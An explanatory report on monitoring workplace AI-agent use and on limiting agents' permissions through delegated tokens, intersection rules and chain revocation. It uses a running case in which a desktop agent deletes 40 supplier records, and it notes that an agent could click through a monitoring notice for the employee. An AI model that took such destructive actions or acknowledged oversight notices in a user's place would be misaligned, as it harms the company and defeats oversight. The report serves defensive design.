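Agent Detector avoids the twin problem by recognising names, so someone has to keep its catalogue up to date. The version in the trial had entries for 39 tools, but not for OpenClaw, which appeared after the catalogue was designed. An earlier version also reported leftovers from GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a computer that didn't have it, because Copilot's software inside a code editor had started using the same folder.

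Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* argues that "static lists of known agents guarantee a blind spot". The company sells a product that uses a language model to identify agents in a customer's software inventory. This could help recognise new agents sooner, but the model can make mistakes and can only identify software that the inventory includes. Agent Detector's general rules can also catch an unlisted agent if it uses a model service in the catalogue.

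### What a monitoring client learns about employees

Device monitoring can intrude further into employees' work than network monitoring, because a client with full rights can inspect local files and running programs even when nothing is sent over the network. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, but to find AI settings it reads parts of other programs' memory that may contain secret keys, then discards the keys' values. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even its limited findings build up into a record of when each person works with an agent.

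Designers can limit the information that leaves the laptop. The report described in Cisco's *AI Discovery* excludes file contents, full file paths and the output of commands. Defender's runtime protection needs much more information, because it can't find a malicious instruction without inspecting prompts and tool results.

If the company in the supplier case could see only the names of programs on the analyst's laptop, it could learn that the analyst had a desktop agent and that the agent was running that afternoon. To find out from the laptop whether the analyst had asked the agent to check with them before deleting anything, the company would have to read the analyst's prompts.

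## Whether to watch employees at all

An employer that reads the analyst's prompts to find out about the supplier records may also learn that the analyst used the same tool to ask about a medical symptom or draft a complaint about a manager. Some employers accept this for the sake of security, while others would rather know less about their staff. Some researchers doubt that watching employees reduces hidden AI use at all.

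### Block, inform or offer something better

The strictest policy is to monitor and block. A company can't retrieve a customer list once an employee has pasted it into an outside chatbot, so it has to stop the request beforehand. Netskope recommends blocking any AI application that is unsafe in every context or has no business purpose, and applying data-loss prevention rules to the rest. It reports that 90 per cent of organisations block at least some AI applications, and that the average organisation has ten blocks that stop someone from using an application.

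Canale and Soulis prefer to inform employees and let them decide what to do. They argue that most people who run unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists, so telling them about it may be the most effective control. They also expect that blocking would push people towards personal devices, and the company would lose the partial view it had. Companies that still want to block an agent can use existing tools.

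A third group wants employers to offer approved tools good enough that nobody needs to use others in secret. Nick van der Meulen, a researcher at MIT, says in PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work* that after a ban, employees will "start looking for workarounds". Similarly, Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that doctors adopt AI faster than anyone can evaluate it, and that hospitals should move faster and involve the people affected in open decisions about which tools to allow.

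A company can combine all three policies, and many do. The real disagreement is about whether control reduces unapproved use or merely hides it.

### What happened after bans

Samsung's ban in 2023 is the best-known example. Bello and Hastings (2026) recount in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* that Samsung allowed employees to use ChatGPT, and within about 20 days three engineers had submitted semiconductor source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting. Samsung responded with a blanket ban. In November 2023, less than a year after allowing ChatGPT, it presented Gauss, its own family of generative models, and said employees were already using it.

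The case provides little evidence about shadow AI, because the engineers leaked the material through a tool that Samsung had allowed. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many Samsung employees kept using ChatGPT on their own devices after the ban.

Canale and Soulis cite Bello and Hastings for a more general finding, that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. This finding comes from a model. It counts how many of seven families of technical control a company uses, such as data-loss rules and web gateways, and calls the share in use *C*. It then calculates *G*, the share of the protection described in AI governance frameworks that a company can't enforce when employees use their own accounts:

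*G* = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9*C*)

In the model, prohibition means a written ban with no technical controls, so *C* is 0 and *G* stays at its baseline of 0.77. With all seven families of controls in use, *G* falls to about 0.08. A company that enforced its ban with a web gateway and data-loss rules would have two of the seven, and its *G* would be about 0.57.

The finding is therefore an assumption about unenforced bans, not a field result. Bello and Hastings make this fairly clear by calling the model directional rather than empirical. They explain the result by saying that a ban doesn't change employees' reasons for using AI. That may well be true, but the equation doesn't include those reasons.

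Interviews give better evidence that bans can lead employees to hide their AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that disallowed generative AI. Some of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it only on a personal laptop, not on company devices. Another, who occasionally supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use. These professionals had unusually strong reasons to break the rule, because giving up AI could make them slower than their colleagues. The interviews therefore can't show how common secret use is elsewhere.

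Bello and Hastings also describe a community bank where an employee used a personal account and a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank disclosed the event to the American securities regulator in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network wouldn't stop someone using a personal device at home, but tighter access might, because the employee would have less to upload.

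Some evidence suggests, however, that blocking AI tools limits their use. In the Australian interviews, the one organisation where shadow AI was not common had blocked unapproved tools early. Netskope says the number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. It credits blocking for the difference, but employees may never have wanted most of the new applications.

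Netskope's figures also can't show whether an employee gave up a blocked chatbot or opened it on a phone instead, because the company's traffic to it stops either way. Blocking probably deters casual use, since retyping a document on another device takes some effort, but the people who benefit most from AI are also the most likely to make that effort.

### When companies supply the tools

Netskope also provides the closest thing to before-and-after data on approved tools. Between October 2024 and October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The share using both rose from 4 to 9 per cent.

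The fall in the share of people using personal accounts may overstate the success of approved tools, because the number of people using AI in the average organisation roughly tripled over the same year. A company that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would have 300 a year later, and 47 per cent of those is 141. If the averages can be combined in this way, the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80 per cent. The data also describe a trend across Netskope's customers, not what happened at particular companies after they introduced an approved tool.

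Employees with a company AI account may still use their own. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) reports that employees use personal accounts for work and company accounts for non-work tasks. According to Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work*, the study found that 64.5 per cent of activity on personal and free accounts was work-related. Harmonic sells software for detecting such use.

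Poor tools may explain part of this. In a survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52 per cent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 per cent said those tools fully met their needs. Of those using unapproved tools, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew. An employee whose manager knows and doesn't object has little reason to switch to an approved tool that works less well.

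Some organisations have published figures on the use of their own tools. A children's hospital launched a chatbot that could safely handle patient information in November 2023, and *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* examines how staff used it. But growth in the use of an approved tool doesn't show that hidden use has fallen, because the new users may not have used any AI before. To show a fall, a company would have to measure unapproved use before and after the launch, preferably comparing branches that had the tool with branches still waiting for it. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

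### What prompts reveal

Approved accounts also contain material unrelated to work. According to Tech Edition, 45.6 per cent of personal AI activity in the Harmonic study took place on employer-paid accounts.

The main privacy objection to monitoring AI use is that a prompt reveals far more than a web address. A gateway log might show that an employee visited a health website, while a prompt could contain their symptoms, their medication and what they feared the illness might be. Illingworth (2026) gives other examples in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, including an application for another job and a grievance about a manager. He points out that Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with its AI assistant, Copilot, and copies prompts and answers to a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them.

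Illingworth also says that no employer has been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into a company AI tool. The objection is therefore about what employers could do with these records. It applies mostly to transcripts and decrypted prompts, and much less to a list of the AI programs on a laptop.

### Stress, performance and rule-breaking

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (2022), Siegel, König and Lazar combined results from 70 independent samples. They expressed each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

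| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring, all studies | Field studies only |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | No separate estimate |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. But results differed a good deal between studies, and some kinds of monitoring looked worse than others. When the monitoring system gave employees feedback, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27. When employees also had performance targets, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25.

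In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that it increases stress. Employees had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive.

The link with rule-breaking is the most awkward for employers, since monitoring is supposed to prevent it. A correlation can't show whether monitoring leads to rule-breaking, because a company might start monitoring after employees misbehave. Chase Thiel and other management researchers therefore ran an experiment, which they describe in Harvard Business Review's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They gave 200 American employees a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those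 who believed they were being watched were more likely to cheat.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same applies to work with agents, but if it does, an analyst who assumes that a security system will catch any dangerous action might check the agent's list of duplicates less carefully.

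Employers who favour monitoring can point to *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014), which found that call-centre employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often. How managers use the results also seems to matter. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which performance was lower and rule-breaking higher when supervisors used monitoring to control employees than when they used it to help employees develop.

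Most of this research is about monitoring employees' performance, and much of the fieldwork took place in call centres. Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier. Software that checks prompts for bank details may bother employees less than software that times their calls, so these results are only a rough guide to AI oversight. The results are more relevant if a manager uses the security team's records to judge performance.

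### Employers who want more AI use

Some employers already judge staff on their AI use, though usually for using it too little. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly track AI use and include it in performance evaluations. The study examined a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal assistant. Many more people tried the assistant, but monthly query counts clustered at exactly 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

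The company later revised the scheme and lowered the target to 100, at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches. The change reduced queries by 30 per cent, and about 90 per cent of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. The number of useful queries barely changed, and monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 per cent.

Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Amazon's leaderboard, which was based on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

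Quotas also make oversight harder. If employees make nearly a third of queries only to meet a target, a security team has more to read and a less accurate picture of how people work. Employees also have more to worry about, because the same record could show that they used AI too little or for the wrong thing.

### Notice and proportionality in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most monitoring of this kind, because logs of an employee's activity are personal data. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them. Canale and Soulis say this will typically be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems rather than consent, which employees can rarely refuse freely. The employer must collect only what it needs and tell employees about the monitoring. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must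 first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise organisations to assume that software that scans every laptop hourly needs such an assessment.

The leading European judgment on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), which the European Court of Human Rights decided under a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. At his employer's request, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company prohibited personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, and when he denied any personal use, it produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld its decision.

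The European court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They hadn't established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". National courts must also consider how much the employer monitored, its reasons, the consequences for the employee and any safeguards. Reading content requires a stronger justification than recording that a message was sent.

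In the supplier case, a narrow investigation would be easier to justify under these tests. If the company had told employees that it kept transcripts and might read them after an incident, it would have a good argument for opening the one session that deleted the records, but a much weaker one for reading all of the analyst's prompts from that month. But the company can't record a session after the event, so it has to collect everybody's transcripts to be able to read one later. Under the GDPR, it has to justify that collection even if nobody ever reads the rest.

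In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It tells employers to have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means and tell workers about the monitoring. It also notes that people expect more privacy at home than in the workplace, which matters for monitoring software on employees' devices because it keeps running when they work from home.

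Some countries also give employees a collective say. In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, a body of elected employee representatives, before it introduces a way of monitoring staff. German works councils have a stronger right. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

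In 2024, a German works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, and the court refused. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) explains that the court held that no monitoring takes place as long as the employer doesn't know who is using ChatGPT, when, how or how much. The council would have had a much stronger case if the employer had supplied company accounts with searchable logs. German employers may therefore find it quicker to tolerate personal accounts than to introduce the managed ones that security teams prefer.

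The EU's AI Act will also require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI system that scored employees on their prompts for an appraisal would probably qualify, but a plain log would not, because it isn't an AI system. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the duty's new start date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR and national employment law still apply.

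### The American approach

American employers have much more freedom to monitor staff than European ones. No general federal law requires a private employer to show that monitoring is proportionate. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages but makes exceptions for consent and some business uses. Employers commonly obtain consent through a staff handbook, which would rarely count as valid consent in Europe.

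State laws fill some of the gap. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice and have them acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies some rights over the data their employer holds about them. But unlike an employer in Paris, an employer in New York that has given proper notice doesn't have to show that it needed that much monitoring.

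### A notice the employee must accept

Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's program, takes a middle course between silent monitoring and blocking. When a scan finds an unapproved agent, a notice opens on the employee's screen. It lists the AI tools on the laptop, marks each one as approved or not, and gives a link to the company's policy and a contact address. The employee can close the notice only by ticking a box and then clicking its one button. The program then records which version of the text the employee accepted. If the agent is still there at the next hourly scan, the notice comes back, because accepting it doesn't grant permission to keep the agent.

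This has advantages over silent discovery. Employees learn what the company has detected while they can still do something about it, and they may learn about an approved alternative. In Ravid and colleagues' research, employees also resented transparent monitoring less. But the notice doesn't replace informing the workforce before monitoring starts, and accepting it isn't consent under the GDPR. Canale and Soulis also recommend a silent trial period to find false alarms. Before such a trial in France, the employer would still have to inform employees and, in larger firms, consult the works council.

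The record does not prove that the employee acknowledged the notice. Canale and Soulis admit that any program running under the employee's account could create the same entry, so an agent could in principle acknowledge the notice on the employee's behalf.

Showing the notice often may also teach people to click through it without reading. An employee who keeps an unapproved agent running would see it about eight times in a working day. Canale and Soulis list this habit as a risk but haven't measured it or tested whether the notice persuades anyone to stop using an unapproved agent.

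In the supplier case, the analyst could have learned from the notice that the desktop agent was unapproved. But if the analyst had ticked the box and carried on, the agent would still have had permission to delete all 40 records.

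## The case for limiting permissions

If the agent's token had not allowed deletion, the accounting system would have refused all 40 requests, whatever the analyst had clicked. Supporters of limiting permissions use cases like this to argue that nobody has to notice an agent deleting records if it can't delete them. The limit works equally well whether the laptop is at home, the model is local or the agent runs in a provider's cloud, because the accounting system checks every request it receives.

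Security engineers favoured limiting permissions long before AI agents existed. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Under *complete mediation*, a system should check every access, not just the login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies both principles to agents' tool calls. The paper reviews 89 sources and finds few documented deployments that reliably keep an agent's actions traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

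The desktop agent used the analyst's permissions, and the analyst sometimes needs to delete suppliers. To limit the agent without limiting the analyst, the company has to give them different credentials.

### Acting as the analyst or for the analyst

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers tokens for both impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the analyst, while a delegation token normally identifies the agent as well.

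Delegation isn't automatically safer than impersonation. The standard allows a company to limit an impersonator's token by scope or time, or to a single use, so an agent with a read-only token in the analyst's name couldn't delete anything. An agent with a delegated token that included deletion could still delete all 40 records. The advantage of delegation is that an administrator can write rules for the agent by name, so the accounting system could refuse every deletion from a desktop agent but still let the analyst delete suppliers through the website.

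*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. It says people commonly hand their own credentials to agents, and it warns against running a local agent under the user's own account, which is what the analyst did.

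### A token that lasts ten minutes

To get a delegated token, the agent contacts the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens. It sends a `subject_token`, which identifies the analyst, and an `actor_token`, which identifies the agent. It can also specify the system it wants to use (`audience`) and the permissions it needs there (`scope`). The analyst's token may contain a `may_act` field identifying who is allowed to act for the analyst, and the server can check that the agent matches it. If the agent leaves out the `actor_token`, the server can issue only an impersonation token.

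Suppose the server approves a request at 14:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, for permission to read suppliers and to archive them. Archiving hides a record but lets someone restore it later. The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `company-login` | The authorisation server that issued the token |
| `aud` | `accounting-system` | The system that should accept it |
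| `sub` | `analyst-17` | The subject, on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` | `{"sub": "desktop-agent-4"}` | The actor, which is the agent using the token |
| `scope` | `suppliers.read suppliers.archive` | The permissions, separated by spaces |
| `exp` | `1796134200` | The expiry time, 14:10, in seconds since the start of 1970 |

The server's reply also includes an `expires_in` value of 600 seconds, because an agent often can't read the token. If the agent tries to delete a supplier, the accounting system refuses because the token has no deletion scope. The token expires at 14:10, and after that the system refuses any request made with it.

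The standard leaves each service to choose its own scopes and define what "archive" means, so a company can only grant permissions as narrow as the accounting system offers. The token in this example is also a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. A thief could use it until it expired, unless the company adopted a method such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which NIST recommends because it ties a token to a key that the rightful holder has.

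### What the user, the agent and the task all allow

The authorisation server still has to decide which scopes to grant. A simple rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

P = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, or the items that appear in both. In the supplier case, P_user contains the analyst's permissions, P_agent contains every permission the company allows a desktop agent to use on anyone's behalf, and P_task contains the permissions that merging duplicate suppliers could need.

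| Permission | Analyst | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Archive a supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete a supplier | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change bank details | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The agent's own limit rules out deletion, and the task rules out changes to bank details. The user's permissions matter when someone else runs the same agent. If an intern who may only read suppliers asked for the merge, the agent would only be able to read. Without P_user in the rule, the intern could use the agent to archive suppliers. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something the person asking isn't allowed to do.

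*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a similar test, with three conditions for an agent's access to a resource. A user who has access to the resource must have delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents. That delegation must cover the resource. The agent must also be working in an active context, such as a project, that covers the resource. The method adds these conditions to a company's existing access rules and leaves employees' own permissions unchanged.

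The agent would still have made its mistake in the supplier case under this rule. With permission only to read and archive, it would have hidden 40 suppliers that the company still used, and some invoices might have gone unpaid until someone restored the records. That is much better than losing the records, but it requires the accounting system to have separate permissions for archiving and deletion. If a single "edit suppliers" permission covered both, the administrator would have to allow both or stop the merge.

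### Handing work to another agent

When the desktop agent passes work to another agent, the second agent's permissions should be no wider than the first's, and the same limit should apply at each later handoff. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent's authority can't exceed the permissions common to every step leading to it. If one step leaves out permission to archive, no later agent in that chain can archive anything.

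Suppose the desktop agent can read and archive supplier records, and it asks the cloud-hosted agent to fetch and compare them. The cloud-hosted agent needs only permission to read, and any helper it starts can have no more than that. In the original case, the desktop agent sent the names and addresses itself, so the cloud-hosted agent needed no access to the accounting system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on access only to the resources that the sub-task needs.

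*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns the principle into five conditions. Compared with the grant it comes from, a new grant may not have a broader purpose, cover more kinds of data, allow more operations or allow results to go to more destinations, and it must allow fewer further handovers. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts creates a helper to format the summary. The helper may send its work only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the helper starts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to time and money, so a grant can't last longer than the one it comes from or exceed what remains of that grant's budget.

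*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a proof that authority can't grow along such a chain. Each handover can only remove permissions or add restrictions, so no later grant can exceed the first. The proof assumes that a checkpoint verifies every handover. The paper also cites a system called cA2A, whose developers report that checks on 5,400 generated chains took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover, which suggests that speed is not an obstacle.

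Existing software doesn't always meet that assumption. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a system in which an agent in planning mode can't edit ordinary files but can start a helper in building mode that can. Token exchange doesn't guarantee narrowing either. It can record a chain of delegation by placing one `act` field inside another, but under the standard, the accounting system must ignore earlier agents when it decides whether to allow a request. Recording a chain doesn't reduce authority at each step, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, so the authorisation server has to apply the reduction itself.

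Delegation can also let agents exceed a limit on quantity. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two. If the desktop agent could archive five suppliers and gave two helpers the same limit, the helpers could archive ten. The agents need a shared count of what remains, and the system has to check the count and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last permitted action.

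Narrowing permissions also doesn't stop an agent from giving bad advice. In the supplier case, the cloud-hosted agent caused the trouble without touching the accounting system, because the desktop agent relied on the cloud-hosted agent's list.

### Revoking permission along a chain

Suppose the desktop agent has given the cloud-hosted agent a token to read supplier records, and the cloud-hosted agent has given a helper its own token. If the security team then withdraws the desktop agent's permission but both tokens remain valid, the cloud-hosted agent and the helper can keep reading the records. Their authority derives from the desktop agent's permission, so withdrawing that permission must also revoke both tokens. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "cascade revocation" in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*.

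Token exchange doesn't do this by default. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so a company has to build cascade revocation separately. Short expiry times help. If no token outlasts the one it came from, all the tokens in this example stop working by 14:10. But the server can issue a refresh token, which lets an agent obtain new access tokens after the original credential has expired. Under the standard, servers typically don't issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary credential for another, but they may do so for work that continues when the user is away. A company that relied on ten-minute limits would have to restrict refresh tokens.

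An agent can still archive many records in seven minutes. To cut it off faster, the accounting system has to check whether the grant is still valid at each request. Ibrahim and Li do this by storing delegations as links in a graph. When an agent makes a request, the system looks for an unbroken path to that agent from a user who has access. If an administrator removes a link, all agents beyond that link lose access unless another path reaches them.

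That exception matters when people share an agent. If a colleague in purchasing has separately authorised the same cloud-hosted agent, withdrawing the analyst's grant shouldn't interrupt the colleague's work. Zhou and Zhang cite VERA, a system that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent authorisation path remains valid.

Revoking the token can't undo what has already happened. The other firm keeps the names and addresses it has received, and the accounting system may still complete a request it accepted just before the cut-off. If the connection failed at that moment, the company wouldn't know whether the record was archived. Revoking the token would prevent a second attempt, but someone would have to check the accounting system to find out whether the first had succeeded.

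### Why job roles fit agents poorly

Companies commonly assign permissions by job, which is called *role-based access control*. Every finance analyst, for example, might be able to read, archive and delete supplier records and change suppliers' bank details at any hour. A person uses only a few of these permissions at a time, and slowly. An agent can work much faster, and NIST warns that it may try several unexpected ways to reach a goal and do damage such as deleting whole datasets.

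Giving agents a role of their own doesn't solve this. A general-purpose agent might merge supplier records in the morning and prepare payments in the afternoon, so its role would need the permissions for both jobs. The role would end up with permissions for everything the agent might ever do, when only those needed for the current job are safe. An administrator could create a separate role for each task, but employees come up with new tasks every day.

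A role also lacks most of the conditions a careful manager would attach to a delegated job. Ibrahim and Li note that traditional roles can't include conditions such as time or device type. They propose types of delegation that expire, apply only in certain circumstances, allow a fixed number of handovers or require approval from several people. Roles are still useful in such a system because the analyst's role supplies P_user, which is a reasonable upper limit on permissions even though it describes poorly what a single task needs.

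### Research designs and what they depend on

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research into four families. Each handles a different part of the supplier case:

| Design | Possible use in the supplier case | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Working out rules from the task | Allow a merge to archive suppliers but not delete them | Rules that match what the analyst meant, and trustworthy information about the task |
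| Identity and delegation | Issue a ten-minute token that names the analyst and the agent | The right scopes, services that verify tokens, and current records of revoked grants |
| Checking actions | Refuse to archive a supplier with a recent order | Checks on every route to the records, and an accurate description of what each tool does |
| Controlling information | Let names and addresses go to the comparison firm but nowhere else | Accurate labels on the data, and sound rules for releasing it |

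MiniScope, for example, selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs. This could give the desktop agent a narrow set, but it wouldn't fix a bad plan. In a design called SUDP, the agent never holds the credential. The user approves a described operation, and a separate program uses the credential to carry out only that operation. AgentBound restricts what an MCP server can do on the machine where it runs, which would help with local servers that otherwise have all the user's access.

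Information-flow control comes closest to addressing the problem of the bad list. CaMeL, the best-known example, separates planning from data processing and tracks where each value came from. A company could use that record to require approval for any archiving based on an outside firm's data. But the analyst's job was to act on the outside firm's list, so the rule would have required approval for every pair, including the correct ones.

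Combining the families creates a further risk, because a restriction can be lost between one system and the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to email one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the token grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. In the supplier case, permission to archive the pairs on an approved list could become `suppliers.archive`, which covers every supplier.

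To prevent this, the working controls must allow only effects that the policy also allows. Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools should come with *effect contracts*, which list the data each operation may send and the changes it may make. Someone would have to keep the contracts accurate as the tools changed, because the check would miss any effect that a contract left out.

### Standards and products

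In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE (a method of identifying running software) and SCIM (a method of creating and removing accounts across systems). The NCCoE also asks the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

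The project would cover agents inside companies, where managers have more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the desktop agent but might not cover the other firm's cloud-hosted agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by NIST's digital identity lead (Galluzzo, 2026). After the August post on old security mistakes, NIST finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026) and published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. By mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The demonstration was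 still only planned, so companies don't yet have a tested NIST design to copy.

The industry largely agrees on the principles. In March 2026 companies and standards bodies answered a separate NIST request for information about securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, among the supporters of separate agent identities, limited permissions and fast revocation. The institute also found a consensus that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these organisations sell identity or security products. Agreeing on principles is also much easier than agreeing on a common format that every accounting system accepts.

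Work on that format is at an early stage. Two internet drafts, which are proposals and not standards, address it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. That version expired on 1 November, though authors often replace an expired draft with a new version. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors. Its June version expires on 17 December.

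MCP already uses OAuth to authorise agents' access, and its specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, so an MCP server for the accounting system has a standard way to require a token. But Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in the MCP specification as coarse, and Ibrahim and Li say that OAuth 2.1 improves security without changing how delegation or scopes work. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions than a short scope name. If the accounting system supported this extension, a token could in principle list the supplier records that the agent may archive.

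Products so far apply only parts of the intersection rule. Okta's experimental Agent Gateway checks the agent's identity and the company's policy. Microsoft 365 Copilot works within the permissions and controls of the customer's organisation, according to Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. This stops Copilot from bypassing existing access rules, but it doesn't limit Copilot to the access each task needs. In many companies, the existing rules already let employees see and change more than they need.

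### When nobody knows the task in advance

The main objection to limiting permissions is that the permissions a task needs (P_task) are usually unknown when the work begins. The analyst asks for a result, and the agent decides how to produce it as it reads the records. The company may therefore grant too little for the agent to finish, or grant everything the agent might need and get little protection from the limits.

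Narrow permissions can even cause the mistake they were meant to contain. An administrator setting permissions for a supplier merge might reasonably allow access only to supplier records. But the evidence that two records belonged to separate branches was in the purchase history, so without permission to read orders, the agent couldn't have discovered its error.

Supporters reply that a company can grant access in stages for each task. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent should first get enough access to explore, then look for a plan that meets a set standard of quality and fits within its current permissions. It should ask for more access only if it can't find one.

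The choice of plan matters because two plans for the same task can need very different permissions. The desktop agent could have compared the records on the laptop instead of sending names and addresses to another firm. If the two methods were about equally accurate, a good planner would choose to compare the records on the laptop, which requires no permission to share data. A system that started with the plan to send the data and only removed unneeded permissions would keep the permission to share, because that plan requires it.

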